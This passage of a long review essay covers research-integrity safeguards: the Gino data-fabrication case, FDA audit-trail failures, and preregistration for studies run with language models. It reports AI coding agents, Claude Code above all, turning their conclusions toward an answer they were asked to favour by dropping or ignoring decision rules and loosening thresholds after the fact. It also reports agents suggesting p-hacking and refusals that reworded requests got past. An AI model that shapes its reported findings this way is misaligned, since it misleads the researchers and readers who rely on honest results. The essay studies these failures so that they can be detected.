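| 2012, signing a pledge | Research assistant's file | Weaker effects in the earlier file; 11 published rows without a match |
| 2014, cheating and creativity | Earlier version of the spreadsheet | A significant difference on a creativity test in the published data, but not in the earlier data |
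| 2015, arguing against one's own views | Qualtrics files | p below 0.001 in the published data, above 0.86 in the originals; 25 published rows with no known source |
| 2020, feelings about networking | Qualtrics file | 168 altered rows |

In March 2023, Amabile, Kaplan and Cole concluded in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* that Gino had committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly on all five allegations, though they were not unanimous on one. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

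Gino denies falsifying data. In response to the 2020 comparison, she suggested that someone with access to her Qualtrics account might have changed the "original" answers after publication, which would make the published file the genuine one. The Harvard Crimson reports that Harvard's investigators considered this possible but not plausible, and that she gave them no evidence that anyone had entered her account to falsify data. But Poets&Quants (2024) reports that Gino could not obtain the account's sign-in and activity logs, which would have been the most direct test of her theory.

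Another test is whether the ratings match participants' own words. Participants in the 2020 study rated how dirty or impure a networking event made them feel and described their feelings in a few words. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) compared the two. One participant who wrote that the event felt "dirty" had given it the highest impurity ratings in the Qualtrics file and the lowest in the published file. Across the 104 rows with altered impurity ratings, the words fit the ratings in the Qualtrics file and contradict those in the published one. For Gino's theory to be true, an intruder must have replaced ratings that contradicted the words with ratings that fit them. Simmons is not neutral, since Gino sued him and his coauthors, but his argument is strong because readers can check it. It shows that the Qualtrics ratings are likely to be genuine,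 but not who changed the published ones.

In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found the correct data for the 2012 study and that Harvard had used the wrong file. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, describes the analysis by Harvard's forensic expert. Excel's record showed that her file was last saved in September 2023, but the laptop's file catalog dated it to July 2010. Copying a file can make the catalog date later than the Excel date, but not 13 years earlier, so the expert concluded that someone had backdated the file. The laptop's activity log also showed someone copying it from a USB drive on the day Excel recorded the last save. Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop had a file with the same name in the same folder, but with different contents.

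Gino swore in an affidavit that neither she nor anyone acting for her had created a backdated file, and that she found this one among materials from her former office. If Harvard's expert is right, the case shows how hard it is to forge a consistent history. One date is easy to change, but other traces remain, some in copies that other people hold.

The courts have not decided whether Gino committed misconduct. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against Harvard but emphasized that he was not ruling on that question (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim, arguing that the finding on the 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disputed (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to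 Reconsider Ruling*). At the end of November the court had not yet ruled on Harvard's counterclaim, which accuses her of supplying a falsified dataset, or on its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence.

### Testing until the drug passes

Drug manufacturers have to test their products and can lose a whole batch if a test fails, so US rules regulate the test records as well as the tests. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets requirements for electronic records and signatures (Part 11 Solutions, *Data Integrity and Compliance FDA Guidance*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cited laboratories under Part 11 for running systems without passwords or an audit trail. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives manufacturers more detailed advice (CGMP stands for "current good manufacturing practice").

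Laboratories have found many ways around these rules. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists conduct that the FDA has cited in warning letters since 2014, including "unofficial" tests of samples, discarded results, and audit trails that staff disabled at the time of an inspection. The list also includes "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the sample passes. This is post-hoc selection, and even a few repeats can greatly raise the chance that a substandard batch passes. Suppose a substandard batch has a 20% chance of passing any single test because of measurement error. A laboratory that tests it up to five times will pass it with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

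Many of the letters concern high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), a method that separates a sample into its components and measures how much of each is present. The analyst injects the sample into the instrument, which produces a chart called a chromatogram. The analyst can quickly repeat an injection and, if the computer is badly configured, delete the results that came out wrong.

The Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, a contract testing laboratory in Delhi, did not turn on the audit trails of its HPLC instruments until the FDA announced an inspection in 2019, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*. Inspectors had criticized the laboratory for the same problem in 2016. Earlier tests on those instruments had no audit trail that could show whether analysts had discarded results, though its absence doesn't prove that they had.

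At AVA Inc, the audit trail was on but did not match other records. The FDA (2026) told the company in April 2026 that the trail for an infrared spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by the light they absorb, was blank from September 23 to 30, 2025. The laboratory's testing records and the instrument's usage log showed drug tests during those days. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed. The software may have failed to record real tests, or someone may have written up tests that never happened. Inspectors also found HPLC charts that an analyst described as trial injections, although the company had revised its procedure in 2022 and apparently no longer required them. The FDA faulted the laboratory for incomplete records, a charge that holds whether or not the spectrometer tests took place.

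These letters help show what makes an audit trail fail, but not how often audit trails catch selective testing, because they describe only laboratories where inspectors noticed a problem.

### Who can edit the record, what it covers and who reads it

An audit trail is of little use if the people whose work it records can change the data without leaving a trace. The compliance firm Ofni Systems reproduces an FDA letter to a laboratory where every analyst had administrator rights and could overwrite or delete raw HPLC files. At a contract laboratory described by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, analysts worked on stand-alone computers where they could also alter the date and time stamps. A trail is also less useful when analysts share an account, because it can show that someone deleted a result but not who. *New FDA Draft Guidance 'Data Integrity and Compliance with cGMP' published*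 lists shared accounts among the questions the agency chose to address.

Inspectors do better with a record that employees did not write. Citeline's *Human-Machine Interface Ratted On Apollo Workers Who Fibbed Batch Data* reports that the FDA compared batch data from workers at Apollo, a drug manufacturer, with the production equipment's record and found that the two conflicted. The research assistant's file served a similar purpose in the Gino case, because Gino could not have changed the assistant's copy by editing her own.

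A secure audit trail can still omit important tests. One laboratory in the Ofni Systems collection had a folder named "Test" with no audit trail, where analysts could delete their injections. Files had disappeared from it, and the company could not say what the injections were, who had made them, or when someone had deleted them. If a log covers only official tests, analysts can run a sample unofficially, see whether it passes, and then decide what to do officially. The Qualtrics comparison has the same weakness. Qualtrics can show what participants answered in a survey, but comparing the published data with the original file for that survey would not reveal that a researcher had run three surveys and published one.

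Finally, someone has to read the audit trail. Another letter from the Ofni Systems collection describes a trail that worked as intended and recorded that an analyst had permanently deleted an injection. The analyst told the FDA's investigator that the laboratory routinely ran more injections than the procedure required and deleted the undesirable ones so that its instruments would pass a check that they were working properly. The trail evidently did not deter this practice. The laboratory where every analyst had administrator rights did not include audit trails in its data review.

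The FDA's guidance therefore covers reviewing audit trails as well as keeping them. According to RAPS, the agency advises staff to review changes to critical data with each record, before they give it final approval. These include changes to finished-product test results, the order of sample runs and sample labels. Under the final 2018 text, a company should review the trail as often as the manufacturing rules require it to review the data, according to *FDA Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP Guidance for Industry finalised*. Where the rules set no frequency, the company should base one on the risks of its own process.

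## Analysis plans that coding agents write for themselves

A coding agent can write an analysis plan, carry it out and keep the log. The drug-factory records failed when the people whose work they described could edit them or choose what went into them. An agent that keeps its plan, results and conclusion in one folder has the same kind of control. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such plans when the person giving the instructions wants a particular answer.

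Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), had to test whether immigration makes the public less supportive of social policy. A 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan had found no general effect. Nate Breznau and colleagues later gave the same question and data to 73 teams of human researchers, whose estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The data come from an international survey that asks people whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, income redistribution and housing.

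Each agent did the whole study 20 times under each of three sets of instructions, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. In each run, it had to write a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis. It then had to follow the plan exactly, apart from minor changes and documented deviations. Finally, it wrote a conclusion in which it judged the hypothesis supported, not supported, or not testable.

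### Design choices and the verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separate two layers of this work. The design layer covers the choices that produce the estimates: countries, survey years, measures of immigration, control variables and statistical model. The verdict layer covers the step from those estimates to a claim about the hypothesis.

That step is easy to overlook because it often takes a single sentence. Suppose an agent finds that immigration goes with lower support on all six survey questions, but the result is statistically significant for only two of them. If the plan requires significant negative results on at least four questions, the agent will conclude that the hypothesis is not supported. If the agent only checks whether most of the estimates are negative, it will conclude from the same data, code and estimates that the hypothesis is supported.

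A decision rule in the plan settles this in advance. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, treated the rule as a separate layer between the design and the verdict. This three-part version is arguably clearer, because an agent can fail to state a rule, or state one and then ignore it.

Human researchers' conclusions also follow only partly from their estimates. Among the 73 human teams, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

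### How many analyses the agents planned and ran

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of specifications in each plan with the number in the results. A specification is one combination of outcome, immigration measure, sample, controls and statistical model. The agent figures come from the runs with standard instructions, and the human figures come from 20 of the 73 teams, chosen at random.

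| Who did the analysis | Average planned | Average reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 |

The counting method exaggerates the apparently large gap between the number of analyses Claude Code planned and the number it ran. The planned number is the number of outcomes a plan mentions multiplied by the number of immigration measures. With seven possible outcomes (the six questions and a combined scale) and three measures, it cannot exceed 21. This count leaves out other checks in the plans. For example, 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with each country removed in turn, which for a sample of 13 countries means 13 more models for every one checked. Many of the "extra" specifications may therefore have been planned.

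Codex reported close to the number of specifications its plans implied on average, but individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. Three runs reported only two, although every Codex plan implied at least 14. These shortfalls are arguably more worrying than Claude Code's surplus. The instructions required the agents to report failed models and document tests they couldn't carry out, and a reader who saw only the two results wouldn't know that the agent had planned at least twelve more.

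Under the standard instructions, the surplus did not lead to exaggerated claims. Most of the two agents' estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams'. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20. Eight of the 72 human teams reached the same conclusion.

### Telling the agents which answer to favor

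In the second set of runs, each agent's instructions described it as a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favored tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. The number of "support" verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be chance.

The third set went further, telling the agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". This conflicted with the standard task's existing rule against tuning results. The methods section describes the condition more mildly, as an instruction to audit the 2014 null result.

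| | Claude Code, standard | Claude Code, told to favor the hypothesis | Codex, standard | Codex, told to favor the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code went from rejecting the hypothesis in nearly every run to supporting it in nearly every run, but its estimates changed much less. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias enters when the agent interprets its results, not when it estimates them.

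This is mostly convincing, but the two are harder to separate than it suggests. The share of significantly negative estimates rose by about seven percentage points, and with only 20 runs per condition, overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real change. Claude Code also changed its methods considerably. For example, it used ordinary linear regression in 22% of its models instead of 60%, and controlled for the type of welfare state in 25% instead of 65%. And because the distribution counts all of a run's estimates equally, readers can't tell from it which of them the agent presented as its main result.

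Claude Code could write a favorable conclusion without producing new estimates. A typical run under the standard instructions produced about 53 estimates, roughly ten of them significantly negative. An agent told to find support could cite those ten and play down the rest, which is post-hoc selection even if the results table lists every analysis.

Claude Code did more or less what its instructions asked, so it would be a mistake to treat this as deception. Alizadeh and colleagues also warn against reading the results as evidence of intent. But a reader who received the plan and the conclusion without the instructions could not know that someone had asked for this answer.

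### What happened to the decision rule

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing rules. Claude Code stated no rule, or wrote a conclusion that didn't mention one, more often than it stated a strict rule and then relaxed it, which was rare. The number of plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8. The strictest kind, which required significant results on a set number of survey questions, fell from 6 to 2. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2.

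The paper gives two slightly different sets of counts for plans with a rule. In its discussion of the runs with a stated belief, the counts are 12 of Claude Code's standard plans and 11 of its belief plans. In the later discussion and the accompanying chart, they are 11 and 9. The paper does not explain the difference, but borderline wording may be the cause, since the counts come from an automated text search that people then checked. None of the main findings depends on this difference.

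The drop from 11 plans to 8 is too small to explain much. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the instruction had no effect on the plans. The drop in conclusions that quote a rule is better supported, since a drop that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

The verdicts also suggest that a rule in the plan does little to restrain an agent told to favor the hypothesis. Under that instruction, 18 of the 20 runs concluded support, including at least 6 of the 8 with a rule and at least 10 of the 12 without one. Rules looked more effective under the standard instructions, where none of the 11 runs with a rule concluded support, compared with 2 of the 9 without one.

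Missing rules therefore can't fully explain the increase in support verdicts. If the verdict had depended only on whether the plan contained a rule, three more plans without one would have added less than one support verdict, but the actual increase was 16. In at least four runs, Claude Code stated a rule in the plan, reached a support verdict, and didn't quote the rule in its conclusion. Some of those runs may have satisfied their rules, especially if the rules were lenient, but the published counts don't show how many did.

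The change seems to have happened in stages. The agent read the instruction before writing its plan, and some plans then contained a weaker rule or none. Its analyses gave much the same mixture of results as usual. When it wrote the conclusion, it generally did not go back to any rule it had stated, and it described the mixture as support.

In three runs, Claude Code loosened its standard more openly. In one, it announced a new rule after seeing the results, choosing "support" as the best single word because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. That count is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because the 18 estimates came from overlapping data and tend to lean the same way. Eighteen fair coins would give 16 or more heads less than once in a thousand tries, but if the estimates always agreed, all 18 would point in the expected direction half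 the time even if immigration had no effect. In another run, Claude Code acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose a loose count over its plan's primary test, which was not significant. In the third, it stretched its threshold to include a result with p = 0.10.

None of Codex's standard plans contained an explicit rule, yet it concluded in only three runs that the hypothesis was supported. When told to favor the hypothesis, it left the rule out of 17 plans and still reached that conclusion only five times. So a missing rule does not by itself cause an agent to overclaim, but it makes overclaiming harder to prove because there is nothing definite to compare the conclusion with.

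The number of Codex runs that used either-or rules also rose from one to five. Such a rule counts the hypothesis as supported if either the number of immigrants already in a country or the flow of new arrivals has a significant negative effect. If there is no real effect and the two tests are independent, this roughly doubles the chance of a false "support", from 2.5% to about 5%. When a rule is explicit, readers can at least see whether it is too lenient.

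### The missing field, and who holds the plan

The task required each plan to specify eleven things, including the countries, survey years, control variables, statistical model and sensitivity checks. The instructions also required one of three verdicts at the end, but they did not require a decision rule stating which results would lead to each verdict. When Claude Code included one, it did so on its own initiative.

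A required field for the decision rule would have made the change in verdicts much easier to detect. The field would need to specify the main outcome and model, the threshold, and what to conclude if the results are mixed. A reader could then apply the rule to the table of estimates and compare the answer with the agent's conclusion. This is consistent with the economics trials that Brodeur and colleagues studied, where registration without a detailed plan made no visible difference.

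An agent reads its instructions before it writes the plan, so under pressure it could write a rule that is easy to satisfy. A reviewer who reads the plan before the analysis starts can spot and reject such a rule. The bigger problem is that an agent can state a good rule and then ignore it, as Claude Code may have done in several runs, so someone or something other than the agent has to apply the rule.

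The agent could write the rule as a short program before the analysis, and the program would then read the estimates and print the conclusion. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that engineers at Meta built for routine reports. Their agent helps staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different users. The agent chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every number. The agent can issue a report only if every required section is filled in and every table and figure links to the output of an approved tool. When the engineers connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum without these constraints, its answers became noticeably less accurate. A similar check could block any conclusion that disagreed with the planned rule.

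Even with the right fields, a plan in the agent's own folder is weaker than a preregistration, because a public registry keeps a dated copy that the researcher can't quietly change. The agent writes the plan, the code, the log and the conclusion. The published settings for Claude Code let it create and edit files without asking for approval, so they wouldn't stop it from revising the plan after seeing the results.

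The survey data were already available when the agents wrote their plans, and only an instruction barred them from analyzing the data first. Another instruction barred them from consulting published results, although they had access to web search. There is no particular reason to think the agents broke these rules, but their plans can't show that they followed them.

The folder also doesn't show other runs. Suppose an agent reaches a verdict of support in 10% of runs, as Claude Code did under the standard instructions. A researcher who keeps starting new runs until one gives that verdict will need ten on average, and has an 88% chance of getting it within 20. The folder from that run will contain a complete plan, working code and a matching conclusion, and the agent will have done nothing wrong. A registry makes this harder only if every run has to be registered before it starts and nobody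 can delete the runs that gave a different verdict.

The seven required outputs did not include a copy of the instructions. The log had to cover software versions, data steps, row counts, implementation decisions and errors. An accurate log could meet all of these requirements and still omit that the researcher had asked for a particular answer. Saving the instructions with the plan would take little effort, and in this experiment it would have exposed the problem more directly than any statistical check.

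### When agents refuse

Agents do refuse some requests to misreport results. In a test described in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked two agents to change a recorded accuracy of 0.710 to 0.85. Both refused and called the request data fabrication. One was Claude Code with Opus 4.7, the same model that changed its verdicts in the immigration study. The other agent's refusal lacked the kind of sentence that the automatic grader searched for, which shows that refusals can be hard to count.

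Changing a recorded number is plainly fabrication, but each step of p-hacking can be legitimate. Analysts have good reasons to drop a day of faulty data or try different controls. An agent that sees only the request often can't tell whether the researcher wants to check a result or manufacture one.

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, tested whether the agents would p-hack on request. According to Daley and colleagues' summary, the agents could recognize and decline such a request, but reframing it could get past the refusal. A refusal is therefore better evidence of how an agent responds to one wording than of what it will do in general. Because a new session can start without any memory of the last, a researcher can try another wording without the final record showing the earlier refusal.

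The instruction in the immigration study took this respectable form by asking for "defensible" alternatives, which a careful researcher also looks for when checking whether a result is robust. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls the outcome of such prompts "specification search laundered through the language of analytical robustness". In that study, agents tried to reproduce published findings, and when the data or code was unavailable, the correct response was to say so. Prompts that pushed for confirmation did not lower either agent's accuracy across all tasks, but on the tasks with unavailable data or code, they lowered it from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Codex's resistance in the immigration study may therefore be specific to that task or wording.

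Both models have since been replaced, and Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, caution that findings about particular agents tend to go out of date quickly. But newer agents in their tests still often reported significant findings in data with no real effects.

P-hacking with agents also occurs outside experiments. Daley and colleagues report that Meta's agent recommended p-hacking techniques in some sessions, such as removing readings from unfavorable days. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. A four-week test contains 22 such periods, and an agent can check them all in seconds, which gives it many chances to find a false positive. Other users named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

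Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after the results were known, and tests extended after someone looked at the data. Users may search freely when diagnosing a fault, but are expected to base product launch decisions on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began. Because the audit covers users' requests as well as the agent's proposals, it can catch a request for a favorable answer that would never appear in the agent's plan.

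## Preregistering for a model that has not been released

Meta can audit its agent's sessions because it has the records, but a researcher working alone can run a whole study in private, look at the result, and only then register a plan. With human participants, a full trial run costs about as much as the study. When a language model supplies the data, a full run may take minutes and cost a few dollars, so the researcher can try dozens of versions and register the one that worked.

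After a private trial run, the time stamp on the plan no longer shows that the results were unknown. The "pre-hacking" that Maziarz describes depends on experienced researchers guessing which designs will succeed, but researchers who have done a trial run already know.

A more detailed plan doesn't help, because a rerun with the same model, prompt and settings will probably give much the same result.

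### Vaccaro's template

The economist John Horton and two colleagues questioned in 2023 whether preregistration is worthwhile for experiments with AI agents. They argued that it works for traditional experiments because their high cost already discourages repeated attempts, but that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report only one.

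Vaccaro writes about behavioral experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. Her example is anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their later estimates toward it. She combined nine models, three sets of background instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

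The scores ran from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and defend the design in each case. At Horton's prices, running all 2,430 versions one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

In her template, researchers state the usual hypotheses, primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule. They also commit to choices that mostly don't arise with human participants.

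| Choice | What the plan should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and date of access, or the hash of a model that anyone can download |
| Settings | Temperature (which controls how random the answers are), random seeds, length limits and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, including examples, and how the model retrieves any documents |
| Unusable answers | Whether to exclude, retry or count refusals and garbled replies |
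| Grading | The prompt and version of any model that scores the answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting that the researcher will try and report |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher has already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses |

The rule on robustness checks guards against selective reporting, which is hard to spot. A finding that holds in three models is much less persuasive if the researcher tried six and reported only the three that worked. The template also allows plans that adapt to early results, as long as the researcher writes the rules first. For example, a researcher might plan to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

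Vaccaro's template addresses private trial runs mainly by requiring a pilot history. Researchers must also declare that they have not begun collecting data. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about both, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. The template should work well for honest researchers, who may not realize how much their first fourteen prompts shaped the fifteenth. But a reader who suspects that a researcher hid some trial runs has little evidence to check the declaration against, so Horton and his colleagues have a point about plans that rely only on a time stamp.

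### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make the rehearsal impossible. Their protocol is for studies in which a language model generates or labels the data, for instance by reading food diaries to judge whether people ate less. It works as follows:

1. The researcher develops the whole procedure on current models, with as many trial runs as they like.
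2. They register the procedure and the analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. They wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. They run the registered analysis on the first such model and report the result.

A vague eligibility rule would let the researcher reject an inconvenient model and wait for a better one, so Thomas and colleagues want the rule to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. A plan might name several model families, set limits on price or benchmark scores, and specify what happens if a company launches a new family. It should also specify when to abandon a model. In their study, Thomas and colleagues discarded a model's results if more than half of its answers were unusable.

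They tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or an AI. The reviews date from 2020, before language models were widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews is presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time.

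Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations, varying the wording, examples, randomness and whether the model judged items one at a time or in batches of ten. One prompt suggested that polished or generic writing could be a sign of AI. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released, using 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

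| Test | Hacks | Also worked on the next model | Share blocked (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 | 74% (54% to 88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 | 73% (58% to 84%) |
| Their own preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 1 | 86% |

The totals above include the preregistered test. Thomas and colleagues filed their plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20. It blocked six of the seven hacks that had worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but seven cases from one pair of models are weak evidence alone.

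### Why the protocol works

Thomas and colleagues partly explain these results by saying that hacks often fail to transfer between models. The food diaries suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many of these "hacks" may have been luck. Of all 184 usable results in that task, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% bar. After a successful hack, the next model crossed it 27% of the time, so success on one model predicted almost nothing about the next. A model choosing at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 results reached. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower bar to detect small shifts.

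In the peer-review task, 12% of usable results crossed the threshold overall, compared with 26% after a hack, so some of those hacks transferred.

Even if most hacks were luck, the protocol is still useful because it stops the researcher from searching for a configuration that works. A researcher free to try all 11 configurations after each release could have found at least one false result on 15 of the 18 models with usable diary answers, and on 12 of 19 in the peer-review task. If they had to commit to a configuration that worked on the previous model, they would have succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan isn't enough, because at least one configuration still produced a false result on four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered theirs.

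Choosing configurations more strategically helped the researcher only a little. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues planted effects of known size in the diary data, the effects replicated on the next model about as often as they did on the original model with resampled data.

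Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. That wait is short for most human researchers but long for an agent that can finish a study overnight.

A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish whichever one succeeds. If each plan has an independent 27% chance of success, ten plans give a 96% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF eventually makes plans public. These defenses look weak against an agent, because it can easily write ten dissimilar plans and OSF can take four years to make them public. A signing service that counts every run would be a stronger check.

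### When does a model count as released?

The protocol assumes that the researcher has no access to the confirmatory model when they register. This is hard to guarantee, even for careful researchers. Thomas and colleagues dated Grok 4.20 to March 31, six days after they registered. That is also the date listed on OpenRouter (*xAI*, 2026), the service through which they ran all their models. But SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) for the xAI programming interface list Grok 4.20 as live on March 10, fifteen days before they registered.

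There is no sign that the researchers used the model early, and their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If they had used the next eligible release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, none of the seven hacks would have carried over. But a less scrupulous researcher could have used those fifteen days to rehearse. A plan should therefore define release as the first day on which any outside customer can use the model through any service. Even then, the company's employees and early testers will have had access sooner.

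### When models resemble each other

The protocol offers less protection if the next model makes the same mistakes as the current one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company, share an architecture or are similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, hacks may transfer between models more often as models improve.

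*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Among human forecasters the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because every forecaster tends to miss a surprising event, and the same prompt won't necessarily mislead two models that share a blind spot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the next model's errors will be independent of those of earlier models.

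Thomas and colleagues found that 7 of 11 hacks carried over when the next model came from the same company, compared with 11 of 56 when it came from a different one. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 3% of the peer reviews as AI-written when it judged them in batches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 13 days later, labeled 13%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two days after that, labeled none. The same-company figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it could easily change with more data.

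A researcher might exploit this by making only one company's models eligible. Thomas and colleagues found that the protocol still blocked at least half of the hacks for each company, though the numbers were small. They also point out that readers could see the restriction in the plan. A stricter rule would require the confirmatory model to come from a different company than the pilot models.

### Other kinds of data

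A new model gives the researcher a new measuring instrument but not new data. Suppose a researcher searches the food diaries for a group of people who happened to eat less on the second day. An accurate new model will find the same fluke in the same diaries. The protocol therefore covers choices about how a model generates or labels the data, but not a search through data that already exist. To guard against such a search, the researcher has to register before gaining access to the data.

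Economists have occasionally preregistered analyses of government statistics before their release. In *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases*, Neumark committed to detailed analyses before going to the data, and found job losses mostly among younger, less-skilled workers. Burlig (2018) called this the only known published study in economics to credibly preregister an analysis of observational data. For *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, Neumark and a coauthor again registered their plan before the release of data, this time covering two years of wage increases.

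When the data already exist, someone else can hold them. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' medical records, never gives researchers the raw records. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data, and the platform runs the finished code on the real records (Bennett Institute, 2025). They can still submit many versions, but a public dashboard lists every job, who requested it and when. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes a lighter safeguard, a log of who has accessed a dataset. Authors could then show that they registered their plan before they obtained the data, although the log would miss a copy shared by a colleague.

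PCI Registered Reports, a service that organizes peer review of study plans, grades each study's protection against bias from 1 to 6. At Level 6 the data do not exist yet. At Level 5 the authors can prove that they haven't accessed existing data, and at Level 4 they only certify it. The lower levels cover authors who already have the data but say they haven't looked at them or haven't yet run the planned analysis. This scale suits surveys and laboratory work better than quick computer experiments. On a literal reading, an experiment that an agent can run in ten minutes belongs at Level 6 until the official run, even if a private run has already produced identical data.

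For an experiment on training methods, the researcher could commit to taking the random seed from a public lottery drawn after registration and ask someone else to hold the test data. The private runs would then predict the result of the registered run less reliably.

Live A/B tests already have some of this protection because their data come from real users over days or weeks, so nobody can generate them in advance. The risk begins when results start arriving and people can search them, as did the users who asked Meta's agent for any significant seven-day period. Daley and colleagues observe that analysts' limited time used to limit such searches. Stopping a test when the results look good is just as effective at producing false positives. A team that checks a test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of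 5%.

Banning open-ended searches would rule out useful ones, though. In one investigation, Meta's agent took ten minutes to find that a metric was double-counted on days when versions of an experiment rotated, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. Meta's audit therefore permits such searches and requires criteria fixed beforehand only for launch decisions. The audit improves on Vaccaro's pilot history by using records of what users asked for instead of their own account. But it doesn't cover analyses run outside the agent, and Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions it has flagged or how often it is wrong.

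## Audits of AI-run studies with and without the run logs

The usefulness of an audit like Meta's depends on how often it is wrong. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured this error rate for audits of AI-written papers. They asked a language model to tell sound AI-run projects from flawed ones, first from the finished paper alone and then with the run logs and code as well.

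The projects came from two open-source systems that can turn a task description into a finished paper without human help. Agent Laboratory works through fixed stages, from a literature review to a report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones. Before auditing any papers, Luo and colleagues tested how the two systems fail.

### A puzzle with known answers

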